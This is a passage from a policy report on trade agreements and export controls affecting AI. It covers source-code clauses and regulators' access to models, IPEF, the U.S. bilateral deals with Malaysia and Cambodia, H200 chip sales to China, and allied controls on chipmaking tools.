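The answer depends on what the regulator asks for and when. The table shows how the U.S.-Japan clause would apply to a Japanese regulator that wants to examine an American company's model.

| The regulator's demand | Under the clause |
|---|---|
| Test the running model over a network before it goes on sale | Allowed, because the tester sees no code |
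| Receive a copy of the weights before the model goes on sale | Probably allowed, because weights are not source code |
| Receive the training code and safety filters of every model before it goes on sale | Barred, unless an exception applies |
| Receive the same code after an accident | Allowed as a specific investigation, with safeguards against leaks |
| Receive the code as a term of a government contract | Allowed, because the agreement leaves out government procurement |

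The conflict arises over routine demands for code. Before a model launches, a regulator might want its training code to help confirm that the developer trained the safeguards as claimed. The developer could object that a rule covering every model is not a "specific" examination, and the regulator could reply that it examines one named model at a time. Neither agreement makes clear who would be right. Both have exceptions for measures needed to protect life or health, but the regulator would have to show that a less restrictive measure would not work.

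In practice, the clauses are a modest obstacle to AI oversight. Evaluators learn most about what a model can do by running it, which the clauses allow, and very little about its behavior from its source code. The clauses would matter more for audits of how a company built a model. They also bind American regulators. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and the issue could arise if those evaluators demanded source code from a Canadian developer before letting it sell in the United States.

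The clause can also include an exception for regulators. The 2020 trade agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom, for example, lets regulators demand source code under laws that protect public safety online. American negotiators could have offered IPEF partners a similar exception.

None of this would have limited BIS, because a source code clause stops the government of a buyer's country from demanding secrets and doesn't affect whether the seller may send the product. Both agreements also have a clause that comes nearer to export controls, which protects the transfer of information across borders for business. Weights sent to a customer in Osaka are information, and so are a model's answers. Japan could have argued that the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models broke that clause. The United States would have pointed to their agreement's security exception, which uses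 the same "considers necessary" wording as IPEF.

### The reversal of October 2023

On 25 October 2023, the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) withdrew its support for digital trade rules that the Trump administration had proposed in 2019. It did so in Geneva, at talks on electronic commerce among about 90 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The rules would have guaranteed free flows of data across borders and stopped governments from requiring companies to store data locally or submit source code for review, as Lawder (2023) explains in *US drops digital trade demands at WTO*. USTR had already paused similar proposals in the IPEF talks, according to *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

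USTR said that many countries, including the United States, were still examining their approaches to data and source code, and that it had withdrawn its support for digital trade positions in WTO talks to leave "enough policy space for those debates to unfold". The trade representative, Katherine Tai, later told the Aspen Security Forum that fighting for the data rules would have meant getting ahead of the domestic debate, according to Chamber of Progress' *USTR discusses withdrawal of support for digital trade positions in WTO talks*.

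Senator Elizabeth Warren welcomed the decision and, according to Reuters' *US drops digital trade demands at WTO*, accused technology lobbyists of trying to use trade deals to thwart regulation. Her concern is reasonable whatever one thinks of the lobbyists. If the United States promises free data flows to a dozen countries, any of them can object to a later American law that restricts data, and so can a company that doesn't want to comply. Trade negotiators would then have made a choice about privacy or AI before Congress had debated it.

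The opponents came from both parties. Representatives Darin LaHood, a Republican, and Suzan DelBene, a Democrat, wrote to Tai on 15 November, arguing that she had consulted Congress too little and had given China and others more leverage over the rules of the digital economy (LaHood and DelBene, 2023). Senator Ron Wyden, the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee responsible for trade, also objected. Murphy (2023), then head of international policy at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, predicted that the impact on American businesses and workers would be "swift and painful". Adam Kovacevich, who runs the industry group Chamber of Progress, defended American leadership in technology as good for jobs and foreign policy and blamed "anti-tech crusaders".

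A year later the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, James Comer, published a staff report on the Federal Trade Commission under Chair Lina Khan. According to Inside Trade, the report alleged, among other things, that the commission had "pressured" Tai on digital trade. The report was a partisan document about an agency Comer opposed. Even if its account is right, a regulator of technology companies would be expected to have an opinion on trade clauses that limit regulators.

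Both sides overstated what was at stake for AI. The clauses the United States gave up would not have prevented tests of models, so regulators gained less room than Warren's argument suggests. The withdrawal also left the agreements with Mexico, Canada and Japan untouched, so American companies kept their existing protection there. Opponents of the withdrawal had the stronger argument about influence. When the WTO negotiators produced a text in July 2024, it had no rules on free data flows, local storage or source code. The United States has made little use of the room to regulate, and Congress had not passed a general law on advanced AI by early December 2026.

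### How the trade pillar failed

Three weeks after the reversal, IPEF leaders met in San Francisco, where Biden had hoped to announce progress on all four pillars. Members concluded talks on the clean economy and fair economy pillars and signed the Supply Chain Agreement. The administration halted its plans for a trade deal because Democrats in Congress, notably Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who faced reelection the following year, thought its labor standards were too weak.

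The digital reversal made this collapse more likely, though it did not cause it. Technology companies and their allies in Congress, the natural supporters of the trade pillar, had just lost the clauses they cared about, and labor's allies distrusted what remained. Partner countries had little reason to rescue a pillar that offered no tariff cuts, and Olson observes that the digital rules reflected American priorities more than the region's. He suggested in late 2024 that the other members could finish the pillar alone, as the CPTPP countries had done, and rewrite the rules on data flows and local storage to suit themselves. They have not done so. The Trump administration has since returned to digital clauses in its bilateral deals.

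### IPEF in 2026

Olson expected Trump to leave IPEF almost immediately, as he had left the Trans-Pacific Partnership. The United States instead remains a party to the Supply Chain Agreement and says little about it. In October 2025 South Korea hosted a crisis exercise on critical minerals, the most recent one known under IPEF. Inside Trade reported that the U.S. government would not discuss its role.

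The partners have kept some of the supply chain bodies running. Before the exercise, South Korea's trade ministry described the crisis network as a "control tower" for sharing information and coordinating policy. Australia took over the labor board from the United States in January 2025 and hosted its first in-person meeting that May, according to the Australian foreign ministry's page *IPEF Supply Chain Agreement*. Australia also leads the team on critical minerals. The United States was elected chair of the Council in 2024, with India as vice chair, for a two-year term due to end in mid-2026.

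The Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, thinks the framework has "little practical role in the near term" because Trump prefers high tariffs and quick bilateral deals, according to Outlook Business' *IPEF Losing Relevance Under Trump's Aggressive Trade Strategy*. The group's Ajay Srivastava adds that companies moving assembly to India or Vietnam still rely on China for components and raw materials, a reliance that a cooperation agreement cannot quickly change.

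Members of the Supply Chain Agreement must wait three years before giving notice of withdrawal, so the United States cannot give notice until 25 February 2027. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, mistakenly gave that as the earliest possible exit date. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice unless the members agree otherwise, so the United States will probably remain a party until at least late August 2027. Until then it can ignore the agreement with little consequence, since the worst it faces is a request for consultations.

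Governments in the region have other forums for the same work. In June 2026 the CPTPP ministers told their officials to speed up work on stronger supply chain provisions, according to a statement published by Global Affairs Canada (2026). The United States is not a CPTPP member, though seven of its IPEF partners are. It has, however, agreed a work plan for 2026 and 2027 with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members include the seven Southeast Asian countries in IPEF. The Independent Singapore's *ASEAN and US endorse new two-year trade work plan* lists the digital economy among the plan's subjects, along with "strategic trade management", the usual name in the region for export controls, which IPEF's own agreements never took up.

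## Bilateral trade deals that bargain over export controls

Starting in 2025, the Trump administration included export controls, which IPEF had left out, in its deals with individual countries. It offered Southeast Asian governments lower tariffs if they promised to match U.S. controls, and it offered China looser controls in return for trade concessions. BIS made the agreed changes to controls on China within weeks. Most of the Southeast Asian promises have not yet taken legal effect.

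### What Malaysia and Cambodia promised

President Trump signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with each country in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Under the Malaysian agreement, the United States would keep its tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19 percent and exempt 1,711 products, which made up about 12 percent of Malaysia's exports to the United States in 2024, according to The Nation's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026).

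Malaysia's main commitment on export controls is in Article 5.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025). Malaysia must match every unilateral export control that Washington has in force, and it must stop its companies from weakening those controls or "backfilling", which means selling restricted buyers what American companies are no longer allowed to sell them.

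U.S. law already covers many sales from Malaysia. A dealer in Penang who resells Nvidia chips to a buyer in Shenzhen needs a U.S. license regardless of Malaysian law. The agreement would add Malaysian enforcement and extend the limits to goods outside the EAR. If BIS stopped American companies from selling a chipmaking tool to a Chinese factory, a Malaysian company with a similar tool of its own design could not fill the order instead. To prevent diversion, Malaysia had already begun requiring permits for exports and transshipments of American AI chips in July 2025. The agreement's article on transshipment concerns goods that evade U.S. tariffs, not smuggled chips.

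Cambodia promised less, as the text in the World Trade Institute's *Cambodia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* shows.

| Subject | Malaysia | Cambodia |
|---|---|---|
| Matching U.S. export controls | All unilateral controls in force | Relevant controls, case by case, when the United States asks |
| Companies on the Entity List and U.S. sanctions lists | Cooperate toward restricting its nationals' dealings with them | Same, for listed parties from third countries |
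| U.S. import restrictions on other countries | Adopt a measure of equivalent effect or agree on a timeline | Adopt similar measures that do not infringe its sovereign interests |
| Foreign investment | Explore a way to screen it for security risks | Share information about it on request |
| New trade deals with other countries | If a deal jeopardizes essential U.S. interests and consultations fail, the United States may end the agreement and restore its April 2025 tariff | The United States may end the agreement if it considers that a deal undermines it or threatens security |
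| New digital trade agreements | Consult the United States first if essential U.S. interests are at stake | Same |

The limits apply only to new trade agreements, so both countries can keep the ones they already have with China. A new agreement with Beijing would be risky, especially for Cambodia, because Washington alone would judge whether it was a threat.

In return for help on security, the United States "may" consider a partner's cooperation when it administers its own export controls, but is not required to. BIS has since required a license for every advanced chip sent to Malaysia, unless the buyer is American. The United States also agreed to lift its arms embargo on Cambodia and restart joint military exercises last held in 2017, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S., Cambodia Sign Reciprocal Trade Agreement* (2025). More than a year later, Cambodia was still in Country Group D:5.

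It was unclear from the start what Malaysia had promised, because U.S. controls kept changing. On the day of signing, those controls included a new rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, which the White House agreed to suspend for China's benefit less than a week later. They also included ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights. Read literally, the agreement would have required Malaysia to match that entry even though BIS had already said it would not enforce it.

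### The technology agreements with Japan and South Korea

On the same trip, the United States signed memoranda called Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and South Korea. They cover cooperation in fields such as AI and quantum computing and, unlike the agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia, are not legally binding. Both countries had more to offer as partners on export controls, since their companies make advanced chips or the equipment to produce them. Japan had already added chipmaking tools to its control list in 2023.

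Japan and South Korea secured lower tariffs mainly by promising investment. *Status of Asian nations' trade talks with Trump* (2026) reports that Japan committed $550 billion to projects in the United States in exchange for a 15 percent tariff ceiling, and that South Korea committed $350 billion, including $150 billion for shipbuilding, to lower its rate from 25 to 15 percent. It adds that Washington has threatened to raise Japan's rate to as much as 20 percent if Japan falls short on its commitments.

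### What the Supreme Court ruling did to the deals

Trump had imposed the April 2025 tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held that this law does not authorize tariffs. Malaysia had therefore made its promises in return for a discount on a tariff that the president had no power to charge. The penalty for signing a rival trade deal also lost its force, because it would have restored the same tariff.

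Trump replaced the tariffs with a 10 percent duty on countries with and without agreements. He imposed it under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which limits such duties to 150 days unless Congress extends them. The Global Trade Research Initiative, the Indian think tank that had also dismissed IPEF, predicted that more governments would leave their deals. Its founder, Ajay Srivastava, asked why they should keep politically difficult concessions if they would face the same tariff without a deal, according to Business Today's *Tariff ruling triggers first exit* (2026).

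On 15 March, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said of the country's trade agreement with the United States, "It is not on hold. It is no longer there, it's null and void" (Malay Mail, *Johari*, 2026). But Malaysia had sent no notice of termination, and the agreement had never entered into force. It would do so 60 days after both governments confirmed that they had completed their legal procedures, unless they chose another date.

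The government continued to treat the agreement as still open. In June it asked a court to throw out a suit that five opposition members of parliament had brought over the agreement (The Star, *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal*, 2026). In July Johari promised to consult parliament before any decision on ratification (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026).

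By November Johari was relying on the agreement to limit new U.S. tariffs. Washington had begun rebuilding its tariffs under section 301 of the Trade Act, which lets the U.S. Trade Representative act against foreign practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory. On 24 July, just as the 150 days ran out, it imposed a 10 percent tariff on Malaysia over forced labor. On 25 November it proposed tariffs on 14 economies over excess factory capacity, with an indicative range of 18 to 25 percent for Malaysia. Johari replied that "you promised us a 19% tariff rate" and that all the tariffs together must stay within it, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027*. The final rate is due in the first quarter of 2027. If Washington accepted his argument, it could add at most nine percentage points to the existing ten.

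The economist Geoffrey Williams argues that Malaysia weakened its own position by retreating from trade liberalization after the ruling, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%*. His account and Srivastava's both fit the events so far. The agreement lost most of its value in February and regained some in November, when a promised tariff ceiling became useful again. But the agreement lets either side impose additional tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices, so Malaysia's legal argument for 19 percent is weak, though it has a political one.

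Other governments in the region are at different stages.

| Partner | Agreement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Signed October 2025 | Unratified; the government still invokes the 19 percent ceiling |
| Cambodia | Signed October 2025 | Takes effect once both governments confirm their procedures; proposed U.S. tariff of up to 18 percent could rise to 25 |
| Indonesia | Signed February 2026, a day before the ruling | Neither country has ratified it; U.S. officials have promised a tariff in line with the agreed 19 percent |
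| Thailand | Joint statement, November 2026 | Final agreement unsigned |
| Vietnam | Framework, October 2025 | Still negotiating; businesses hope for a deal in December |
| Japan | Technology memorandum and tariff deal, 2025 | Tariff of up to 15 percent, which could rise to 20 |
| South Korea | Technology memorandum and tariff deal, 2025 | 15 percent rate maintained, but Washington says it could rise |

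Trump and Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, signed their joint statement in Manila on 17 November. Thailand would eliminate tariffs on American exports and remove many other trade barriers, according to International Business Times' *Trump Announces Thailand Tariff Pledge. $2.6 Billion In Farm Deals* (2026). Despite the progress on trade, BIS had released the rule that requires a license to send advanced chips to Thailand the day before the signing.

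### How the agreements affect model weights

The main texts of the Malaysian and Cambodian agreements do not mention artificial intelligence or model weights. The Japanese and South Korean memoranda are not binding, so they could not have put weights on a control list.

Two general clauses in the Malaysian agreement could still apply to weights. If the agreement entered into force and BIS later adopted a new control on weights, Malaysia's promise to match all unilateral U.S. controls would seem to cover it. Malaysia would then have to write a rule for a technology that neither government had named during negotiations. Cambodia would have to act only if the United States asked it to.

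The other clause bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there. This goes further than the source code clauses in the U.S. agreements with Japan, Mexico and Canada, which probably don't cover weights. A developer's unpublished weights are proprietary even if they don't count as source code.

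The exception for regulators did not expand to match. A Malaysian regulator investigating an accident may demand a model's source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, but the exception does not mention other proprietary knowledge. The regulator could therefore probably obtain the code, which reveals little about how a model behaves, but not the weights. Malaysia could cite another article, which recognizes its rights under World Trade Organization agreements to pursue public policy objectives. It could also test the model over a network, if testing does not itself count as access to technology. Cambodia's agreement contains the same ban and a similar exception.

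### H200 sales and the 25 percent tariff

After meeting Xi Jinping in the autumn of 2025, Trump said in December that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chip in exchange for 25 percent of the sales. On 15 January 2026, BIS changed its licensing policy from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. According to BIS, an applicant must certify, among other things, that:

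- its sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity needed for them;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and block unauthorized remote access;
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips in the United States before export.

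The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. To ship all of them under the cap, Nvidia and AMD would have had to sell about 1.76 million of the same products in the United States.

The testing condition also lets the government collect its money. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, and BIS still presumes denial for chips sent to China from anywhere but the United States. The chips must therefore enter the United States, where they incur a 25 percent import tariff that Trump ordered the day before the BIS rule took effect. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) explains that the tariff covers chips in two narrow bands of performance, which match the H200 and the MI325X. It exempts chips for American data centers, research, start-ups, repairs and several other domestic uses. Importers can normally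 reclaim most of a duty when they re-export the goods, but the order rules out refunds. The duty on a hypothetical order of 1,000 chips with a customs value of $30,000 each would be $7.5 million.

A direct charge would have been hard to defend in court because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and ECRA forbids fees for license applications. The tariff rests on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) justifies the tariff by citing American dependence on foreign semiconductors. That reasoning fits the tariff badly, since the tariff exempts foreign-made chips that stay in American data centers but applies to those sent on to China.

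Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the sales in January, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" under controlled conditions (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026)). Nvidia's Jensen Huang had argued that shutting American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

Beijing turned out to be the bigger obstacle. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. According to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, and several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each.

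Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips from the H200 product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. The tariff on the full $2.4 billion would have been $600 million. The United States had given up a presumption of denial in exchange for that revenue and a share of a market that the Chinese government was trying to close.

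### The suspended affiliates rule

BIS published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025 to close a gap in the Entity List that let a blacklisted company do business through an unlisted subsidiary. Under the rule, any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies automatically faces the same restrictions, and BIS adds the owners' stakes together. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a chip distributor and another owns 25 percent, the distributor is restricted because their combined stake is 55 percent. Any company in which the distributor holds at least half is restricted too.

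Nine days later, China announced broad new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, each side agreed to suspend its controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States would suspend the rule for a year "in return for" the suspension of China's rare-earth licensing, as Kharon (2025) reported. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the U.S. suspension alongside tariff cuts and lists soybean purchases among China's commitments.

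The suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025) took effect on 10 November 2025 and reinstates the rule automatically a year later. BIS said it would keep evaluating the security interests involved, but it did not say that the danger from unlisted subsidiaries had diminished. It expected the suspension to reduce license applications by only about 245, a small number for a rule that mattered so much in the talks, though the estimate excludes sales that companies would have abandoned without applying.

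In September 2026 the two governments extended their truce to 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). Four days before the Affiliates Rule was due to return, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the rule's suspension to the same date in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS gave no substantive reason for the delay, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The firm advises companies to prepare their ownership checks now, since BIS can bring the rule back without further notice.

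BIS still added other controls during the truce. Its rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad took effect ten days after the extension. Trump and Xi are expected to meet in Miami in December, where they could extend the truce again before the January deadline.

### Chips in return for investment

The draft that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026 would reportedly have made this kind of bargaining part of the licensing rules by requiring buyers of the largest chip orders to invest in American AI infrastructure. The November rule on renting chips contains no such condition.

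One argument for the condition is that a buyer with billions of dollars in American data centers has assets that U.S. authorities can reach if it diverts its chips. But the investment would not show who was using the chips. An Indian company could pay for a data center in Texas and still rent its computing power in Mumbai to a customer that BIS would have refused. Only inspections and customer checks address that risk.

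Individual deals still use this approach, such as the one that pairs license-free chips for the United Arab Emirates with Emirati investment in the United States. A deal like this lets officials weigh one buyer's security record better than a general rule based on order size does. Its terms also depend on how much the buyer can pay, and few governments in the Indo-Pacific could match the Emirati offer.

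### Leverage, credibility and policy freedom

The U.S. government argues that trade deals can extend its export controls to places where American law alone has limited effect. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) calls this "economic security alignment", and USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* and *The United States and Cambodia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* both list cooperation on export controls as part of it. Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, Malaysia's trade minister when it signed its agreement, told parliament that the deal protected jobs and access to a vital market and "does not surrender Malaysia's sovereignty" (The Vibes' *ART* (2025)).

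There is some evidence that bargaining over export controls gives the United States leverage. Malaysia signed a promise to match U.S. controls, which no IPEF agreement had required, and China suspended its rare-earth controls when Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule. There is less evidence of lasting alignment. Malaysia and Indonesia have not ratified their agreements, and Malaysia's permit requirement for American AI chips predates its deal.

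The main harm from bargaining over export controls is to their credibility. BIS justifies its rules on national security grounds, and ECRA lets it skip public comment and most court review partly because security decisions are supposed to differ from ordinary economic regulation. When a government trades such a rule for rare earths, other countries have reason to expect the next one to be negotiable. An ally that gave up sales to China at Washington's request may also wonder whether an American company will soon be allowed to make those sales.

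Supporters of the AI OVERWATCH Act in Congress want to remove the most advanced chips from this kind of bargaining by permanently banning their sale to China. A ban would restore some credibility but take away a concession a president might need in the next dispute over rare earths. The administration can fairly reply that it never offered China the best chips. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest, and Trump refused the company's requests to sell the more powerful Blackwell line.

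Partner countries object that they bear most of the obligations. Malaysia would have to follow controls that BIS writes without consulting it, while the United States keeps the right to raise tariffs for security reasons and to restrict chips sold to Malaysia. Tengku Zafrul's defense has some basis in the agreement's text, because Malaysia would adopt the controls through its own regulatory process and could leave on 180 days' notice. But if Malaysia rejected a particular U.S. control, Washington could respond under its own trade laws, and the agreement provides no neutral panel to judge the dispute.

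## How Japan and the Netherlands joined U.S. chip-tool controls

Malaysia promised in a 2025 trade agreement to match U.S. export controls but has not yet ratified it. Japan and the Netherlands wrote similar controls into their own law in 2023, without a trade agreement. Both countries have companies that make machines for chip factories. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon wafers, and is the only supplier of the most advanced kind, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Tokyo Electron and other Japanese companies make machines that coat, etch and clean the wafers. Without the Dutch and Japanese governments' help, Chinese factories could have bought from these companies much of what BIS had stopped American companies from selling.

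### Why Wassenaar could not do it

Countries usually agree on such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, COCOM's successor. Its 42 members include the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, but not China or Taiwan. They keep one common list of weapons and another of goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. According to the arrangement's website, each member decides alone whether to allow a sale. Listing a machine therefore commits Japan to require an export license for it, but not to refuse one for a Chinese buyer.

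Members decide by consensus, normally at one meeting a year, so Russia has been able to block updates to the list since it invaded Ukraine, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The other members cannot easily expel Russia because it would have to vote for its own removal, a report cited by WorldECR (2024) notes.

Wassenaar still functions on less contested items. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* finds that members of the main export control groups made incremental updates to their lists in 2025 despite the war. It also finds that Russia's veto led a growing number of states, and the European Union, to adopt the blocked controls on their own. A commentary republished by CFISSBD calls this approach "Wassenaar minus one". Governments that agree on an item each add it to their own control list with the same technical description, without needing Russia's consent.

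Russia was one obstacle to controlling exports to China through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but there were two others. The arrangement's stated policy is not to target any state or group of states, and waiting for its yearly meeting would have given Chinese buyers a long time to stock up on tools.

### Three governments, three rules

The United States had persuaded the Dutch to block an important sale before any of the new rules existed. During Trump's first term, ASML was due to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The machine had too little American content for U.S. law to apply, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte. American officials shared an intelligence assessment, and the Dutch let the export license lapse, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X. ASML has never sold an EUV machine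 to China.

The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security acted alone in October 2022. It restricted American chipmaking equipment, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required licenses for Americans who support the production of certain chips in China. American toolmakers had to stop supplying and servicing China's most advanced factories, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could continue.

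U.S., Japanese and Dutch officials reached an understanding in Washington in late January 2023. They did not publish its terms, so outsiders can only infer them from the rules that followed. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July 2023. The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September and covered some deposition tools and ASML's more advanced immersion machines. The immersion machines use deep ultraviolet light, an older technology than extreme ultraviolet, and pass it through water to print finer details.

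Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch rule named China. Japan required licenses for every destination but offered a simpler procedure for 42 friendly countries and regions. This let the government present the change as an ordinary update to its control list, although exporters to China faced the full procedure.

The Netherlands extended its rule in September 2024 to two older immersion machines, and in April 2025 to certain measuring and inspection equipment.

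### How an exemption rewards a partner

A government might prefer to write its own rule so that its own officials make the licensing decisions, as happened with two older ASML machines. In October 2023, BIS lowered its usual 25 percent threshold for American content to zero for certain lithography machines going to advanced Chinese factories, unless the exporting country had put them on its own control list. ASML then needed American licenses to ship its NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i models to those factories. After the Dutch government added both models to its list, they were still controlled, but ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington.

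The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the same idea into a general system on 6 September 2024. *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added items that Wassenaar had not listed, including quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and the technology for the newest type of transistor, and required a license to export them anywhere in the world. It also created License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC), which removes that requirement for exports to countries with equivalent controls on the same item.

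Countries qualify for the license exception item by item. By 2 December 2024, fourteen partners had qualified for at least one of the 26 entries in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). The United Kingdom and the Netherlands had qualified for all 26, and Japan for fourteen, some only in part. Australia and New Zealand were the only other Indo-Pacific partners on the list, which did not include South Korea or Taiwan.

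An American company selling a quantum computer to a laboratory in Delft would have needed a license between 5 November 2024, when compliance began for close partners, and 2 December, when the Netherlands qualified for an exemption. A sale to a laboratory in Seoul would still have needed a license on 2 December, although BIS presumed that it would approve such applications. The exemption is therefore a modest benefit for a close ally, mainly saving paperwork and waiting time.

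The December 2024 rules offered a larger reward. BIS had found that Chinese chipmakers kept buying foreign-made tools that depended on American technology. Two new foreign direct product rules brought many of those tools under the EAR. One covers specified advanced tools going to Macau or any D:5 country. The other covers a longer list of tools going to certain companies on the Entity List, wherever those companies are.

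A foreign tool can fall under these rules just because it contains a chip from a factory that uses American equipment. BIS considers such equipment so common that it presumes any chip was made with it. A toolmaker could hardly avoid the rules by removing American parts, because almost every modern machine contains chips.

BIS then exempted the exporters it expected other governments to control. The table shows how the advanced-tool rule applies to a covered type of etching machine that contains such a chip and is bound for a factory in China.

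| Exporter | U.S. license needed under the December 2024 rule? |
|---|---|
| A Japanese company shipping from Japan | No; Japanese law applies |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary shipping from Japan | Yes |
| A South Korean company shipping from South Korea | Yes, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
| An American company's subsidiary shipping from Malaysia | Yes, unless Malaysia has equivalent controls |

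A country can qualify for the exemption by adopting equivalent controls or by being one of the 33 countries in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024). The list includes Japan, the Netherlands, most of the rest of Europe, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but not South Korea or Taiwan. BIS explained that the listed governments belong to multilateral export control groups and have the legal power to control the most important tools, but it did not require them to have used that power. Japan and the Netherlands therefore kept the exemption even where their rules were looser than the American ones.

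### What happened to China's purchases

Chinese purchases of foreign tools rose after the three governments tightened their rules. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that China's share of ASML's equipment sales went from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024. The article also puts the number of DUV machines in Chinese factories at 340 or more, over twice as many as at the end of 2023. A House committee report cited in NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools* found that China spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking tools in 2024, or 39 percent of the main suppliers' worldwide revenue.

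Part of the increase was stockpiling. Japan's rule took effect nine months after the American one and the Dutch rule nearly eleven, so Chinese buyers had time to order. They could also legally buy many older machines. Weak demand for chips elsewhere in 2023 also raised China's share, so the figures overstate the effect of the gaps.

China's share of ASML's sales has since fallen. It was 29.1 percent of net sales in 2025, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, and 19 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

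The controls look more effective when measured by what Chinese factories can make. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, makes AI processors for Huawei on DUV machines, which must repeat printing steps that an EUV machine would do once. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that about 40 percent of the chips on each of these wafers work, compared with the usual 80 percent. SMIC therefore needs about twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips, and each wafer takes more printing steps. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, thinks Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have.

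Much of that effect comes from the refusal to sell EUV machines, which began in 2019 and depended on one company in one country. Allied controls on the more widely available DUV tools have done less, and they have also helped Chinese toolmakers find customers. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of China's tool market rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, though Beijing's subsidies also encouraged this shift.

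### Servicing and the MATCH Act

The largest gap is in servicing machines already in China. American toolmakers cannot service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but Dutch and Japanese companies can, even for models their governments no longer let them sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Chip factories rely on servicing to limit downtime and improve the machines' performance.

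Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close such gaps. It would write the existing controls on chipmaking tools into law, so that no president could lift them alone, and extend them to nearly all immersion DUV machines. Allies would have 150 days to adopt comparable rules, including on servicing. Under the Senate bill, the administration could extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days. If diplomacy failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to control the allies' machines directly.

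The 150-day deadline is tight. After the January 2023 understanding, Japan took about six months to put its rule into force and the Netherlands about seven, so both would have missed the deadline without an extension but met it with the full one. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* notes that new controls on DUV machines would need demanding legislative work in both countries.

According to CSIS, U.S. pressure connected with BIS's Affiliates Rule helped lead the Dutch government to take control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of ordinary chips in the Netherlands, in the autumn of 2025. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages stopped production at Honda plants in Mexico.

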